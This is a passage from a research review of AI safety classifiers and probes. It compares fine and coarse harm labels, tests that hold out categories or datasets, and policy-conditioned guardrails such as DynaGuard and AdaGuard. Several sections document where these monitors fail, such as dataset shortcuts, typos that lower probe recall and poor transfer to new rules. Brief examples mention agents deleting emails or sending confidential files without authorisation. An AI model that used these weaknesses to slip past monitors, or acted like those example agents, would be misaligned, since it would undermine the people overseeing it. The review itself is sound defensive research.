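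The missing experiment, which would test whether training on harm categories improves binary safety classification, would be easy to run. GLiGuard's training already leaves out tasks at random, so its developers could leave out the harm categories every time to get a coarse-label version with the same texts and network. They could train a third version on categories shuffled at random among the unsafe texts. If it did as well as the version with the correct categories, any benefit would come from having an additional task and not from information about harm. The comparison should use only the binary output, at a fixed false positive rate.

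### Interference between categories

Learning many categories can also make a classifier worse at some of them. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this task interference in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They argue that a single model has difficulty fitting categories with very different boundaries. For example, an AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a safety rule, but its actions have little in common with hate speech or malware.

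GuardZoo is a benchmark that combines examples from nine datasets, with 32,460 samples and 15 harm categories. RouteGuard, built by the same researchers, splits the categories among five specialist classifiers. A router, itself a language model, reads each conversation and either passes it as safe or sends it to one or more specialists. Each specialist lists the violations it finds in its own domain, and the system blocks the conversation if any specialist finds one.

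Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with single models they trained on all 15 categories. Both started from Qwen3Guard. RouteGuard's specialists always had 0.6 billion parameters, while its router varied in size. In the table, macro-F1 weights every category equally, while micro-F1 pools all the category decisions, so common categories count for more.

| System | Safe-or-unsafe F1 | Category macro-F1 | Category micro-F1 |
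|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, 0.6B | 89.81 | 62.65 | 69.83 |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 88.67 | 67.76 | 70.58 |
| Single model, 4B | 91.38 | 69.93 | 71.27 |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 91.45 | 70.24 | 71.88 |
| Single model, 8B | 91.26 | 70.54 | 71.84 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 91.48 | 70.99 | 72.21 |

With the smallest router, specialisation raised category macro-F1 by 5.1 points but lowered verdict F1 by 1.1 points. With the larger routers, all differences were below one point. RouteGuard also has a size advantage in this comparison. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router and five specialists, it has about 3.6 billion parameters in total, and the single 4-billion-parameter model beats it on all three measures.

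The results for each domain show where interference occurs. The scores are macro-F1 on the categories within the domain.

| Domain | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Specialist, 8B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 93.62 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 83.66 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 80.29 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 83.31 | 82.80 |
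| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 71.82 | 74.23 |

In agent safety, the specialist outperforms the single model by more than ten points at both sizes. Many of the examples in this domain are records of an agent's actions, which look quite different from ordinary chat. The specialist's advantage is smaller in the other domains, and in two of them the single model sometimes does better. Interference may depend more on how different the inputs and rules are than on the number of categories. Splitting fraud into ten types of scam would probably cause less interference than adding agent logs to a chat classifier.

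Part of RouteGuard's advantage may also come from combining several models. Mo and colleagues built a second system from five generalist models, each trained on all the categories with a different random seed. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router that picked two generalists per conversation, this system scored slightly higher than the specialists on category macro-F1, but the specialists scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter router.

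Mo and colleagues then tested the systems on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, which they had kept out of training. The harm categories were the same as before, so this tested the systems on new data, not on unlisted harms. On the verdict, the single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model got an F1 of 36.94, while RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router got 66.33. Llama Guard 3, also a single model trained on all the categories, got 66.11, so the choice of base model mattered about as much as the division into specialists. On category micro-F1, RouteGuard kept a clearer lead over Llama Guard 3, with 53.00 against 46.38.

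RouteGuard's verdict F1 was 25 points lower on the new sources than on the familiar ones, but that gap exaggerates the decline in its performance. Its accuracy fell by only two points, from 89.19% to 87.09%. Together, these figures imply that at least 58% of the familiar test examples were harmful, but at most 26% of the new ones. A smaller share of harmful examples lowers F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

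All the single models in this study were trained on fine labels, so the study can't show whether learning 15 categories helps or harms the verdict. That would require a comparison with a model trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels. The study does show interference in naming categories, but hardly any in deciding whether to block.

*Calling the Bluff* (2026) gives some evidence that training a model to identify harm types can make it worse at judging severity. Its system predicts both for harmful chat dialogues. A linear classifier using features from a pretrained RoBERTa model rated severity correctly 91.7% of the time. After joint training on harm type and severity, accuracy was 81.8%, and a smaller model lost about nine points. The researchers conclude that the features that best separate types of harm are not the ones that best measure severity. The joint system differs from the linear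 classifier in other ways too, so the loss may not be entirely due to the harm types. Severity bears more directly on the decision to block than category does, so a developer who adds category labels should check that blocking decisions are still as accurate.

### Uneven accuracy across listed harms

Existing classifiers are much better at detecting some harms than others. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them on *POLY-GUARD*, a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples that is unrelated to the PolyGuard-Qwen classifier. To build it, they extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and social media. They then used language models to write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that complied with it.

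On the categories from Instagram's policy, the average F1 across all classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Within a domain, the standard deviation between categories was generally above ten points, which is hidden stratification on a large scale. A low score may only mean that a classifier was not designed to detect that category. Azure AI Content Safety scored zero on finance, as expected, since none of its four categories covers money. Identity misrepresentation may also be missing from many developers' lists.

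Llama Guard's list of harm categories grew from six in the first version to 14 in the fourth. Between these versions, average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605. F1 for misinformation improved the most, from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 for hate speech, which was on the list from the start, peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions cover more risks but can lose accuracy on common ones.

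In the same paper, however, Llama Guard 2 outscored Llama Guard 4 in all seven domains apart from social media. On examples based on the European Union's data protection law, F1 was 64.4 for Llama Guard 2 and 6.0 for Llama Guard 4. Meta also changed the base model and the training data between versions, so neither the gains nor the losses can be attributed to the longer list of categories.

Most of the errors in Kang and colleagues' tests were missed harms. On social media, where half of the examples were harmful, average precision was 0.701 and average recall only 0.479. For classifiers that miss this many harms, extra category outputs could be worth some additional false positives.

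### Disagreement over fine labels

Finer labels give annotators more to disagree about. For GuardZoo, Mo and colleagues had three language models from different companies label every sample. All three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 samples, or 62%, and people settled the rest. Agreement on the verdict alone must have been at least that high, but we can't tell from the 62% how many disputes were only about categories. The human annotators of AEGIS2.0 agreed about 74% of the time, though on different texts and with different rules.

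Many of these disputes may have no single right answer, since 35% of the unsafe samples in the finished benchmark belong to more than one category. GPT-4.1 assigned only one category to each of GLiGuard's unsafe training examples, some of which come from the same source as GuardZoo's. If a similar proportion of GLiGuard's examples belong to more than one category, about a third of them are missing at least one label. GLiGuard's loss treats every missing category as absent.

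Categories remain hard to tell apart even for a model trained on 1.5 million examples. The largest SafeAtlas model chose the labelled category for 76.7% of 3,900 risky items, and GPT-5.4 did so for 73.3%. The SafeAtlas model was right on 88% of items labelled as risky financial practices but only 53% of those labelled as false beliefs. One of its most common errors was to classify fraud as a violation of personal property, and the boundary between those two categories is also unclear in S-Eval.

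People also often disagreed with the five SafeAtlas levels. When five annotators rated 600 items, their most common choice matched the dataset's level for only 52.5% of items, though it was within one level for 83.8%. The model trained on the dataset's labels matched the annotators' choice more often than those labels did, at 59.8%. Training on many examples seems to have averaged out some of the labeling errors. This result is more encouraging than the image experiments in which 10% random label noise eliminated the benefit of fine labels, though confusing two adjacent levels is also a milder error.

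### Thin categories

Splitting a category leaves fewer examples in each part. In the GuardZoo results, macro-F1 is consistently lower than micro-F1, which suggests that the classifiers do worse on rare categories. The gap is widest on the new data sources, where RouteGuard with the 8-billion-parameter router had a micro-F1 of 53.00 but a macro-F1 of 30.37.

The HaloGuard developers say a fine taxonomy risks inconsistent boundaries, noisy labels, and subcategories with too few examples. To address the last of these, they set a target number of examples for each subcategory and had a language model write them. The dataset averages about 430 examples per subcategory, including harmless ones, but these are spread over 46 languages, with at most eight per subcategory in each language other than English.

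In the developers' multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless prompts in English, 68.5% in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. They attribute the higher rates to thin coverage, noting that harmful examples make up only 28.7% and 30.1% of the data for these two groups, respectively, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share is even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, and their false positive rate was 22.5%, almost the same as for English. A shortage of harmful examples therefore can't be the main cause, and generating more of them may not solve the problem.

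## How classifiers handle harms left out of training

Researchers can't collect test examples of a harm that nobody has thought of, but they can simulate the situation by removing a known harm, such as copyright violation, from a classifier's training data and then checking how many copyright requests it catches. Small choices in the design of this held-out category test can make a classifier look much better or worse than it would be on a truly unlisted harm.

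### The held-out category test

For copyright violation, a careful version has five steps:

1. Label every harmful text with all the categories that apply to it.
2. Remove every text that involves copyright from the training data, even if it also belongs to another category. In the test set, keep only harmful texts that involve copyright and no other category.
3. Train one classifier on the remaining data and another on a dataset of the same size that still includes copyright.
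4. Choose a cutoff for each classifier so that both flag the same share of harmless texts, such as 1%.
5. Compare the two classifiers' recall on the copyright test set.

Because harm categories overlap, holding one out of training also means removing texts that belong to both it and another category. In the question-and-answer dataset from *BeaverTails* (2023), the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408. A researcher who held out hate speech but kept texts with both labels would leave a good deal of hate speech in the training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a thorough way to separate two categories. A language model gave each example every label that fitted, and the researchers kept the examples that belonged to the first category but not the second, then checked them by hand. They also removed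 overlapping examples from the test data, and ran the experiment only if at least 50 examples for the first category were left.

This filtering can discard a lot of data if many texts belong to more than one category. The remaining texts are also the most clear-cut members of their category, so they may be easier to classify than real traffic.

Removing a category also removes data, so the two training sets need to be the same size. Otherwise, a fall in recall could come from having fewer examples overall. Training an existing safety classifier further on data that leaves out copyright violations would not be a held-out test, because the classifier may have learned about them in its earlier training. Starting from a chat model that has been through refusal training raises the same problem.

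Researchers who leave copyright harms out of training also have to decide whether to keep harmless texts about copyright. If they do, every copyright text in the training data is labelled safe, and the classifier may learn that the whole subject is safe. Removing these texts leaves the classifier with no examples of the subject to learn from. Keeping them is probably more realistic, because ordinary training data contains harmless texts on almost every subject.

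Measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate prevents a classifier from appearing to generalise merely because it flags more of everything. AUC is no substitute for this measure, as *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) shows with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as its input. Adding about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.998 to 0.993, but lowered its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%.

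The harmless test set should also include questions about copyright. Without them, a classifier that flagged every mention of copyright would get perfect recall with no added false positives. The set should also be large. With 1,000 harmless texts, only ten lie above a cutoff that flags 1% of them, so a few unusual texts could shift the cutoff considerably.

### Four topics removed from WildGuardMix

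The held-out test in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* follows part of this procedure. The researchers removed four randomly chosen WildGuardMix topics together from the training data and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on the full dataset.

| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
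| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The score for disinformation is less impressive than it looks because WildGuardMix has a similar category, causing material harm by spreading misinformation, which stayed in the training data. Fraud is related to cyber attacks, and violence probably shares some content with hate speech. Copyright has no obviously similar category on the list, and it is the only topic on which the classifier did much worse. These results suggest that classifiers can catch a harm left out of training when it resembles a listed one, but four topics are too few to establish this.

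F1 is also hard to interpret here. If all the test prompts on a topic are harmful, precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall. The copyright scores would then mean that recall fell from 77% to 45%. For example, the full classifier might have caught 24 of 31 prompts and the retrained one 14. A test like this can't measure false positives, so the retrained classifier could have become more or less likely to flag harmless prompts. It also had less training data than the full classifier, and the researchers' description of the experiment doesn't mention removing texts that fall under more than one topic.

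### Why a random test split overstates generalisation

Classifiers are rarely tested on harms left out of training because developers usually split their data at random. They shuffle all their examples, train on perhaps 80% and test on the rest. Some use cross-validation, which repeats this until every example has been used for testing once. For example, they might divide the data into five parts and train five classifiers, each on four parts, then test each on the remaining part. With either method, every kind of harm and the style of every source appear in both training and testing.

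A prompt's style can reveal its label. A developer might take all the harmful requests from AdvBench, a list of blunt demands for harmful help, and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A classifier could then score almost perfectly by recognising which list a prompt came from, while learning little about harm. A random train-test split would not expose the problem because the test prompts come from the same two lists.

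In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes on seven language models missed most harmful requests from datasets absent from training. The probes were more than 98% accurate on random splits, but they caught only 0% to 30.5% of requests from HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% from AdvBench when those datasets were absent from training. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was more than 95% accurate on most of the random splits, so the probes could have scored well there without any understanding of harm.

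The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. Most of the false positives disappeared when GPT-4o rephrased the requests in a different style, because the probes had learned to associate the original phrasing with harm.

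These tests changed the source of the prompts but did not deliberately remove any harm from training. A classifier may fail on a new dataset because it relies on the wording of its training data, even if that data covered every harm in the new dataset. In a held-out category test, by contrast, recall can be too high if the held-out category comes from the same datasets as the others, because the classifier may detect it by their shared style.

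### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much random splits exaggerate performance, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model has to process, such as an email). Fomin merged two similar datasets, then trained a probe on all but one of the resulting datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

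| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models had almost identical scores in cross-validation, but their scores on new datasets differed by up to nine points. Performance also varied greatly between datasets. On one of them, accuracy with the Llama model was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not. On another, the difference was only 1.2 points.

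Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so identifying one of these datasets was enough to label its prompts correctly. A classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations was correct 96.6% of the time.

To find out how much the probe relied on such cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A probe gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset i in turn and calculated how much of the weight remained in the worst case:

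r_j = min_i (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

A feature with r_j near 1 is useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if r_j was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The Llama share ranges from 14% with a limit of 0.3 to 56% with a limit of 0.7.

These shortcuts may not cause the gap. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because the classifier relied on other features instead. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

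David and colleagues repeated the test with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, and accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%. This test is larger but not independent, because Fomin is one of the researchers and both studies come from the security company Zenity.

### Leaving out a kind of attack

An appendix to *When Benchmarks Lie* holds out every dataset of a given type at once. The table compares this with holding out one dataset at a time. For the three malicious types, the figures are close to recall.

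| Type of prompt | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole type held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

These types are kinds of attack, not harm subcategories, so the large drop for harmful requests doesn't show that classifiers miss unlisted harms. The "harmful requests" are AdvBench and HarmBench, which both cover many harms. Removing them takes direct requests for harmful help out of training, but the jailbreaks that remain contain similar requests wrapped in role-play. Fomin attributes the drop to how close the two datasets are in the model's activations, which makes each one good training data for the other.

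Recall varies even between datasets of the same type. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. This 48-point gap is larger than the effect of removing the whole type. The probe also used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 throughout, so some of the recall may have been lost because scores were generally lower, and a new cutoff could recover it. Mo and colleagues found that RouteGuard did worse on new data, but this is similarly limited evidence about unlisted harms, because the sources changed while the list of categories stayed the same.

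### Probes on XSTest and OR-Bench

Using the same alarming words in harmful and harmless prompts can make wording less informative. XSTest does this with 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones, such as how to kill a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest with four base models, which had not yet been tuned to follow instructions.

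Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven. Most groups differ in how the harmless prompts use an alarming word, such as in a homonym or a figure of speech, rather than in the kind of harm. The discrimination and privacy groups come close to being harm categories, but prompts elsewhere in XSTest may involve the same harms.

The probes' average AUC on the unseen groups ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across the four models. The best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached 0.728, and one that used single words reached 0.679. The probes beat the best text-only classifier on all eight groups, including discrimination and privacy, with all four models. They therefore used information beyond the words, and it came from models that had not been through refusal training.

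This advantage shrank on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and acceptable ones that sound harmful. The probes trained on XSTest had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840 there, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default cutoff, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the acceptable ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test that used only everyday prompts as harmless examples would have missed most of the false positives.

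The cutoff also did not transfer between datasets. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Part of the problem is that all the scores shifted down on OR-Bench, so a researcher who used one cutoff for both datasets could wrongly conclude that the probes were almost useless on new data.

Choosing a new cutoff does not fix every error. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful requests and 70 closely matched legitimate ones. Some probes that separated AdvBench requests from harmless XSTest prompts well did much worse on the matched requests, and errors remained after the researchers recalibrated the cutoff. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, report a similar weakness in a probe whose AUC was close to 1 on matched pairs but 0.78 when they held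 out the hardest category of XSTest.

All the probes in these studies learned from safe-or-unsafe labels, so the results show how far probes can generalise from coarse labels, but not whether finer labels would work better.

### Hate speech against groups absent from training

Research on hate speech offers a closer parallel to harm subcategories, because many datasets record which group a post attacks. When a group is absent from the training data, hatred of that group is a new subtype of a listed harm, so it should be easier to catch than an unlisted harm.

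Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, built a separate collection of posts for each of ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, and Black people. They trained the small language model DistilBERT on one collection at a time and tested it on all ten, averaging over five training runs. F1 was often above 70 on the group used in training and below 40 on the others.

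This study avoids two of the problems described above. Each collection contained equal amounts of hate speech from the same four datasets, so a change of source cannot explain the drop. Hateful posts also made up 30% of every collection, so the F1 scores are comparable. But each classifier learned from attacks on just one group, which is a much harder test than leaving out one group and training on the other nine. The amount of training data also varied, from 1,816 posts for Christians to 27,960 for women.

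The classifiers did better on groups that resembled the one in their training data. Yoder and colleagues combined the groups into three categories: race and ethnicity, religion, and gender and sexuality. Classifiers trained on race or religion did better on the other of those two than on gender and sexuality. Posts often mix race with religion, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as the same group. Similarity between harms may explain both these results and the drop for copyright in WildGuardMix.

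*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) uses the milder design, leaving out two groups and training on the rest. Unusually, it uses fine labels to train the classifier to ignore which group a post concerns instead of predicting it. One network learns to predict the group from the classifier's representation of the post, while another learns to filter out the information that makes this prediction possible.

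On posts about the missing groups, this method had F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.77 on one dataset and 0.66 and 0.73 on another. It had the best F1 of six methods in three of the four tests. All six were designed to reduce differences between groups, and none was an ordinary classifier with coarse labels, so it is unclear whether the group labels helped. Test posts had to mention at least one missing group but could also mention groups included in training, which may have raised the scores.

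Existing moderation systems can also do badly on new groups. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) added three groups, one of them Trump voters, to HateCheck, a standard set of test posts. Llama Guard's F1 fell from 0.887 on the original groups to 0.420 on the new ones. The F1 of the commercial service Perspective fell from 0.851 to 0.143, while that of OpenAI's service fell only from 0.996 to 0.923. Nobody removed the new groups from the systems' training data, so these are not held-out tests. A low score could also reflect a policy that does not protect voters for a particular politician.

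*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark that separates new targets from new wording. One test combines unfamiliar groups with familiar threats and insults, another does the reverse, and a third makes both unfamiliar. A test of safety classifiers could do the same, for example with copyright requests in the style of the training data and fraud requests in a new style.

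### Removing categories from the list but not from training

Some studies change the taxonomy at test time rather than the training data. *ProGuard* (2025) removed a random half of the categories from each list and asked models whether unsafe content fitted any that remained. Models such as GPT-4o-mini tended to force it into one of the remaining categories, which is an error in naming the harm rather than in judging whether the content is safe.

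*Shieldstral* tests its classifier on 90 categories with different boundaries from those used in training. The training taxonomy puts 13 kinds of crime in one group, while the test taxonomy splits crimes into three. But the two taxonomies cover similar harms, so the test mostly measures how well the classifier handles unfamiliar definitions of familiar harms. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) uses public benchmarks as a stand-in for unseen categories. Both classifiers receive a description of what to look for, which gives them information about a new harm that an ordinary classifier would lack.

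### The experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether fine labels help with unlisted harms, researchers would have to test classifiers on a category held out of training while varying only how detailed the training labels are. The dataset would need a safe-or-unsafe label, a category and a subcategory for every harmful text. Each category should draw on several existing datasets, as in the hate speech study by Yoder and colleagues, so that removing a category does not also remove a source.

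For each category, the researchers would remove its texts and any close neighbour, then train three classifiers on what remains. The classifiers would have the same texts, starting model and number of training steps, and differ only in whether they learned coarse labels, categories or subcategories. A fourth classifier, trained on shuffled category labels, would be a control, as in the test proposed for GLiGuard. Ideally, the starting model would not have been through refusal training.

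The verdict has to be based on the total probability of harm rather than the most probable class. No listed class fits an unlisted harm, so its probability is especially likely to be spread over several harmful classes, and a rule based on the top class would put the classifiers with fine-grained labels at a disadvantage.

Each setup should run with several random seeds, since two runs with the same data can differ by as much as the effect being measured. The held-out category also needs enough test examples. If two classifiers disagree on 15% of the requests, the test needs about 470 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in recall at the 5% significance level. Small public datasets contain far fewer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) had only 292 harmful training prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark combined,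 before any division into categories.

The two accounts of fine labels predict different results. In a hypothetical example, the classifier with coarse labels catches 90% of fraud if its training data includes fraud and 70% if it doesn't.

| Effect of fine labels | Recall on fraud, listed | Recall on fraud, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse labels, for comparison | 90% | 70% |
| Teach something general about harm | 94% | 76% |
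| Improve only the listed categories | 94% | 70% |
| Produce narrow detectors | 94% | 62% |

The researchers should also hold out single subcategories, such as investment scams, while keeping other kinds of fraud in the training data. Fine-grained labels could help with these new subtypes without helping with a category that is missing entirely. Reporting how similar each held-out harm is to the closest harm in the training data would show how different a harm can be before the labels stop helping.

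Existing studies have tried most parts of this design separately.

| Study | Left out of training | Coarse and fine labels compared | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | Four harm topics | No | F1 |
| Fomin | Whole datasets; kinds of attack | No | AUC; accuracy at a fixed cutoff |
| Tsatsos | Groups of prompt types | No | AUC |
| Yoder and colleagues | All targeted groups but one | No | F1, averaged over five runs |
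| *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* | Two targeted groups | No | F1, AUC |
| Son and colleagues | Nothing | Nearly, on Korean hate speech | Recall at fixed precision |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | Yes, on images | Accuracy |

The studies that leave harms out of training all use one level of label detail, and the two that compare levels test only on categories seen in training. A study could combine the two approaches at modest cost. With 14 categories, three levels of detail and five seeds, the main experiment takes 210 training runs, and the classifiers of equal size that keep the category take another 210. The base version of the classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* has only 86 million parameters, so a university group could afford all 420 runs at that size and then repeat a few with a larger model. Labelling enough texts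 accurately at all three levels would probably cost more than the training.

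## Adding a harm category after training

A held-out category test shows how a classifier handles a harm that is in neither its training data nor its input. An operator who discovers a new kind of misuse can instead describe it to the classifier. For example, once Sangfor's researchers had noticed gambling requests in their traffic, they could write a definition of the harm. An ordinary classifier has to be retrained before the definition has any effect. A policy-conditioned classifier receives the rules as input with each text, so the operator can add a rule and use it immediately.

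The rules don't have to concern harm in the usual sense. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot offered by mistake. Harm taxonomies do not normally list unauthorised refunds, but an airline might well want a classifier to catch them.

### Learning to apply a rule

The loss of a binary classifier depends on the text x and its label y. A policy-conditioned classifier also takes the rules r as input, so its loss is

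−ln P(y | r, x)

This formula does not force the classifier to use the rules. If each text always had the same label in training, the classifier could ignore them and still reach a low loss. The training data therefore needs texts whose label changes with the rules, such as a request for an online roulette betting strategy from a user who mentions being 30.

| Rule in the prompt | Correct verdict |
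|---|---|
| No help with gambling | Violation |
| No help with gambling for anyone under 18 | No violation |
| No help with fraud | No violation |
| Games of chance played for money are off limits | Violation |

A classifier that has simply learned to block gambling gets the second and third rows wrong. One that looks for the word "gambling" in the rules misses the violation in the last row.

*SingGuard* (2026), which describes Ant Group's classifier for text and images, explains in detail how to build such data. The developers pair each text with different versions of the rules: the full taxonomy, part of it, a single rule that may be irrelevant, or several rules merged and reworded. They also vary the titles and numbering. Then they edit the rules themselves, for example by adding an exemption or requiring evidence of intent, and relabel the same text under the edited version. They also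 use a language model to write rules on matters outside the taxonomy. The developers of the first Llama Guard varied its prompts too, but they did so by removing and renumbering categories from a fixed list.

To vary DynaGuard's training data, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined and paraphrased these into 40,000 policies. Most concern business conduct, such as refusing discounts or accepting returns only within 60 days. GPT-4o labelled each simulated conversation one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules more reliably than long lists. The classifier was then trained to detect whether a conversation broke any rule in the whole policy. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample that favoured difficult cases.

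In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to records of what AI agents do. They made some training examples by changing only the policy, and others by changing only a fact in the record, such as whether the user had authorised an action. Small differences in a policy's wording can matter. For example, an agent that tries to send a confidential file and fails breaks a rule against attempting to send it, but not a rule against sending it.

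### Performance on unfamiliar rules

Hoover and colleagues tested whether learning to apply business rules also helps a classifier detect harm. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different data and measured F1 on harmful responses from WildGuardMix and on DynaBench, their own test of 543 conversations. No individual rule in DynaBench's test set appears in its training set. The three trained versions in the table used the same number of training examples.

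| Training data | WildGuardMix | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Four safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench rules only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Training on the safety datasets barely improved the model's handling of new rules, but training on the DynaBench rules, which include no harm taxonomy, raised its F1 on harmful responses by 27 points. This is good evidence that practice applying one kind of rule helps a model apply another. But the base model's pretraining data probably already included a lot about harm, so the DynaBench training may mostly have taught it how to do the task. A few of the DynaBench rules also touch on sensitive subjects, such as one that forbids references to warfare.

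The variety of rules accounts for only part of the 27-point gain. With safe-or-unsafe labels alone, F1 on WildGuardMix reached 53.2, and the rest of the gain came when Hoover and colleagues added written reasoning and reinforcement learning. The version trained on safety data was still 11.6 points better at detecting harm, so a developer who already knows which harms matter should include examples of them in the training data.

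AdaGuard and DynaGuard have also been tested on each other's benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, a test of 1,000 examples that Feng and colleagues built along with their training data. About half the examples in each test are violations, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Classifier | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 0.6B | 82.60% | 51.38% |
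| AdaGuard, 4B | 89.30% | 71.82% |
| AdaGuard, 8B | 89.50% | 76.80% |
| DynaGuard, 4B | 67.30% | 74.22% |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 64.10% | 80.11% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 59.00% | 51.57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.10% | 83.06% |

Both families do much better on the test that resembles their own training data. The smallest AdaGuard is the extreme case, scoring 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety and little better than chance on DynaBench. It seems to have learned patterns specific to one dataset and very little about applying rules. But many AdaptiveSafety examples are records of agents using tools, while DynaBench consists of conversations with chatbots, so the drop could come from unfamiliar texts as well as unfamiliar rules. Feng and colleagues caution that the DynaBench results do not establish transfer to new tasks without further training.

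Qwen3Guard received the rules too, but it still applied its fixed taxonomy and caught only 1.9% of the DynaBench violations. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, beat both families on DynaBench and came second to AdaGuard on AdaptiveSafety. Much of the ability to apply an unfamiliar rule may come from a model's general skill at following instructions, which is weaker in small classifiers.

The largest AdaGuard was about as accurate on long policies as it was overall, scoring 88.4% on those with 51 to 100 rules. It was less reliable at naming the rules an agent had broken, giving the complete and correct list in 77.1% of AdaptiveSafety examples.

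### Recognising harm and following a changed rule

A classifier can score respectably on many tests without using the policy it is given, because most violations look bad under any policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a test for image classifiers that removes this shortcut. It has 265 images, each paired with between seven and eight different policies on average. For instance, a policy for medical education permits nudity that a family policy forbids. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a medical setting, and a program applied each policy to those facts to produce the label.

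The benchmark's policy shift score uses pairs of examples with the same image but different correct verdicts. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it gets both examples right. A classifier that flags every image would have a shift score of zero, but an F1 of about 67, since roughly half the examples are violations. Random guessing would give a shift score of about 25.

| System | Mean F1 | Mean policy shift score |
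|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
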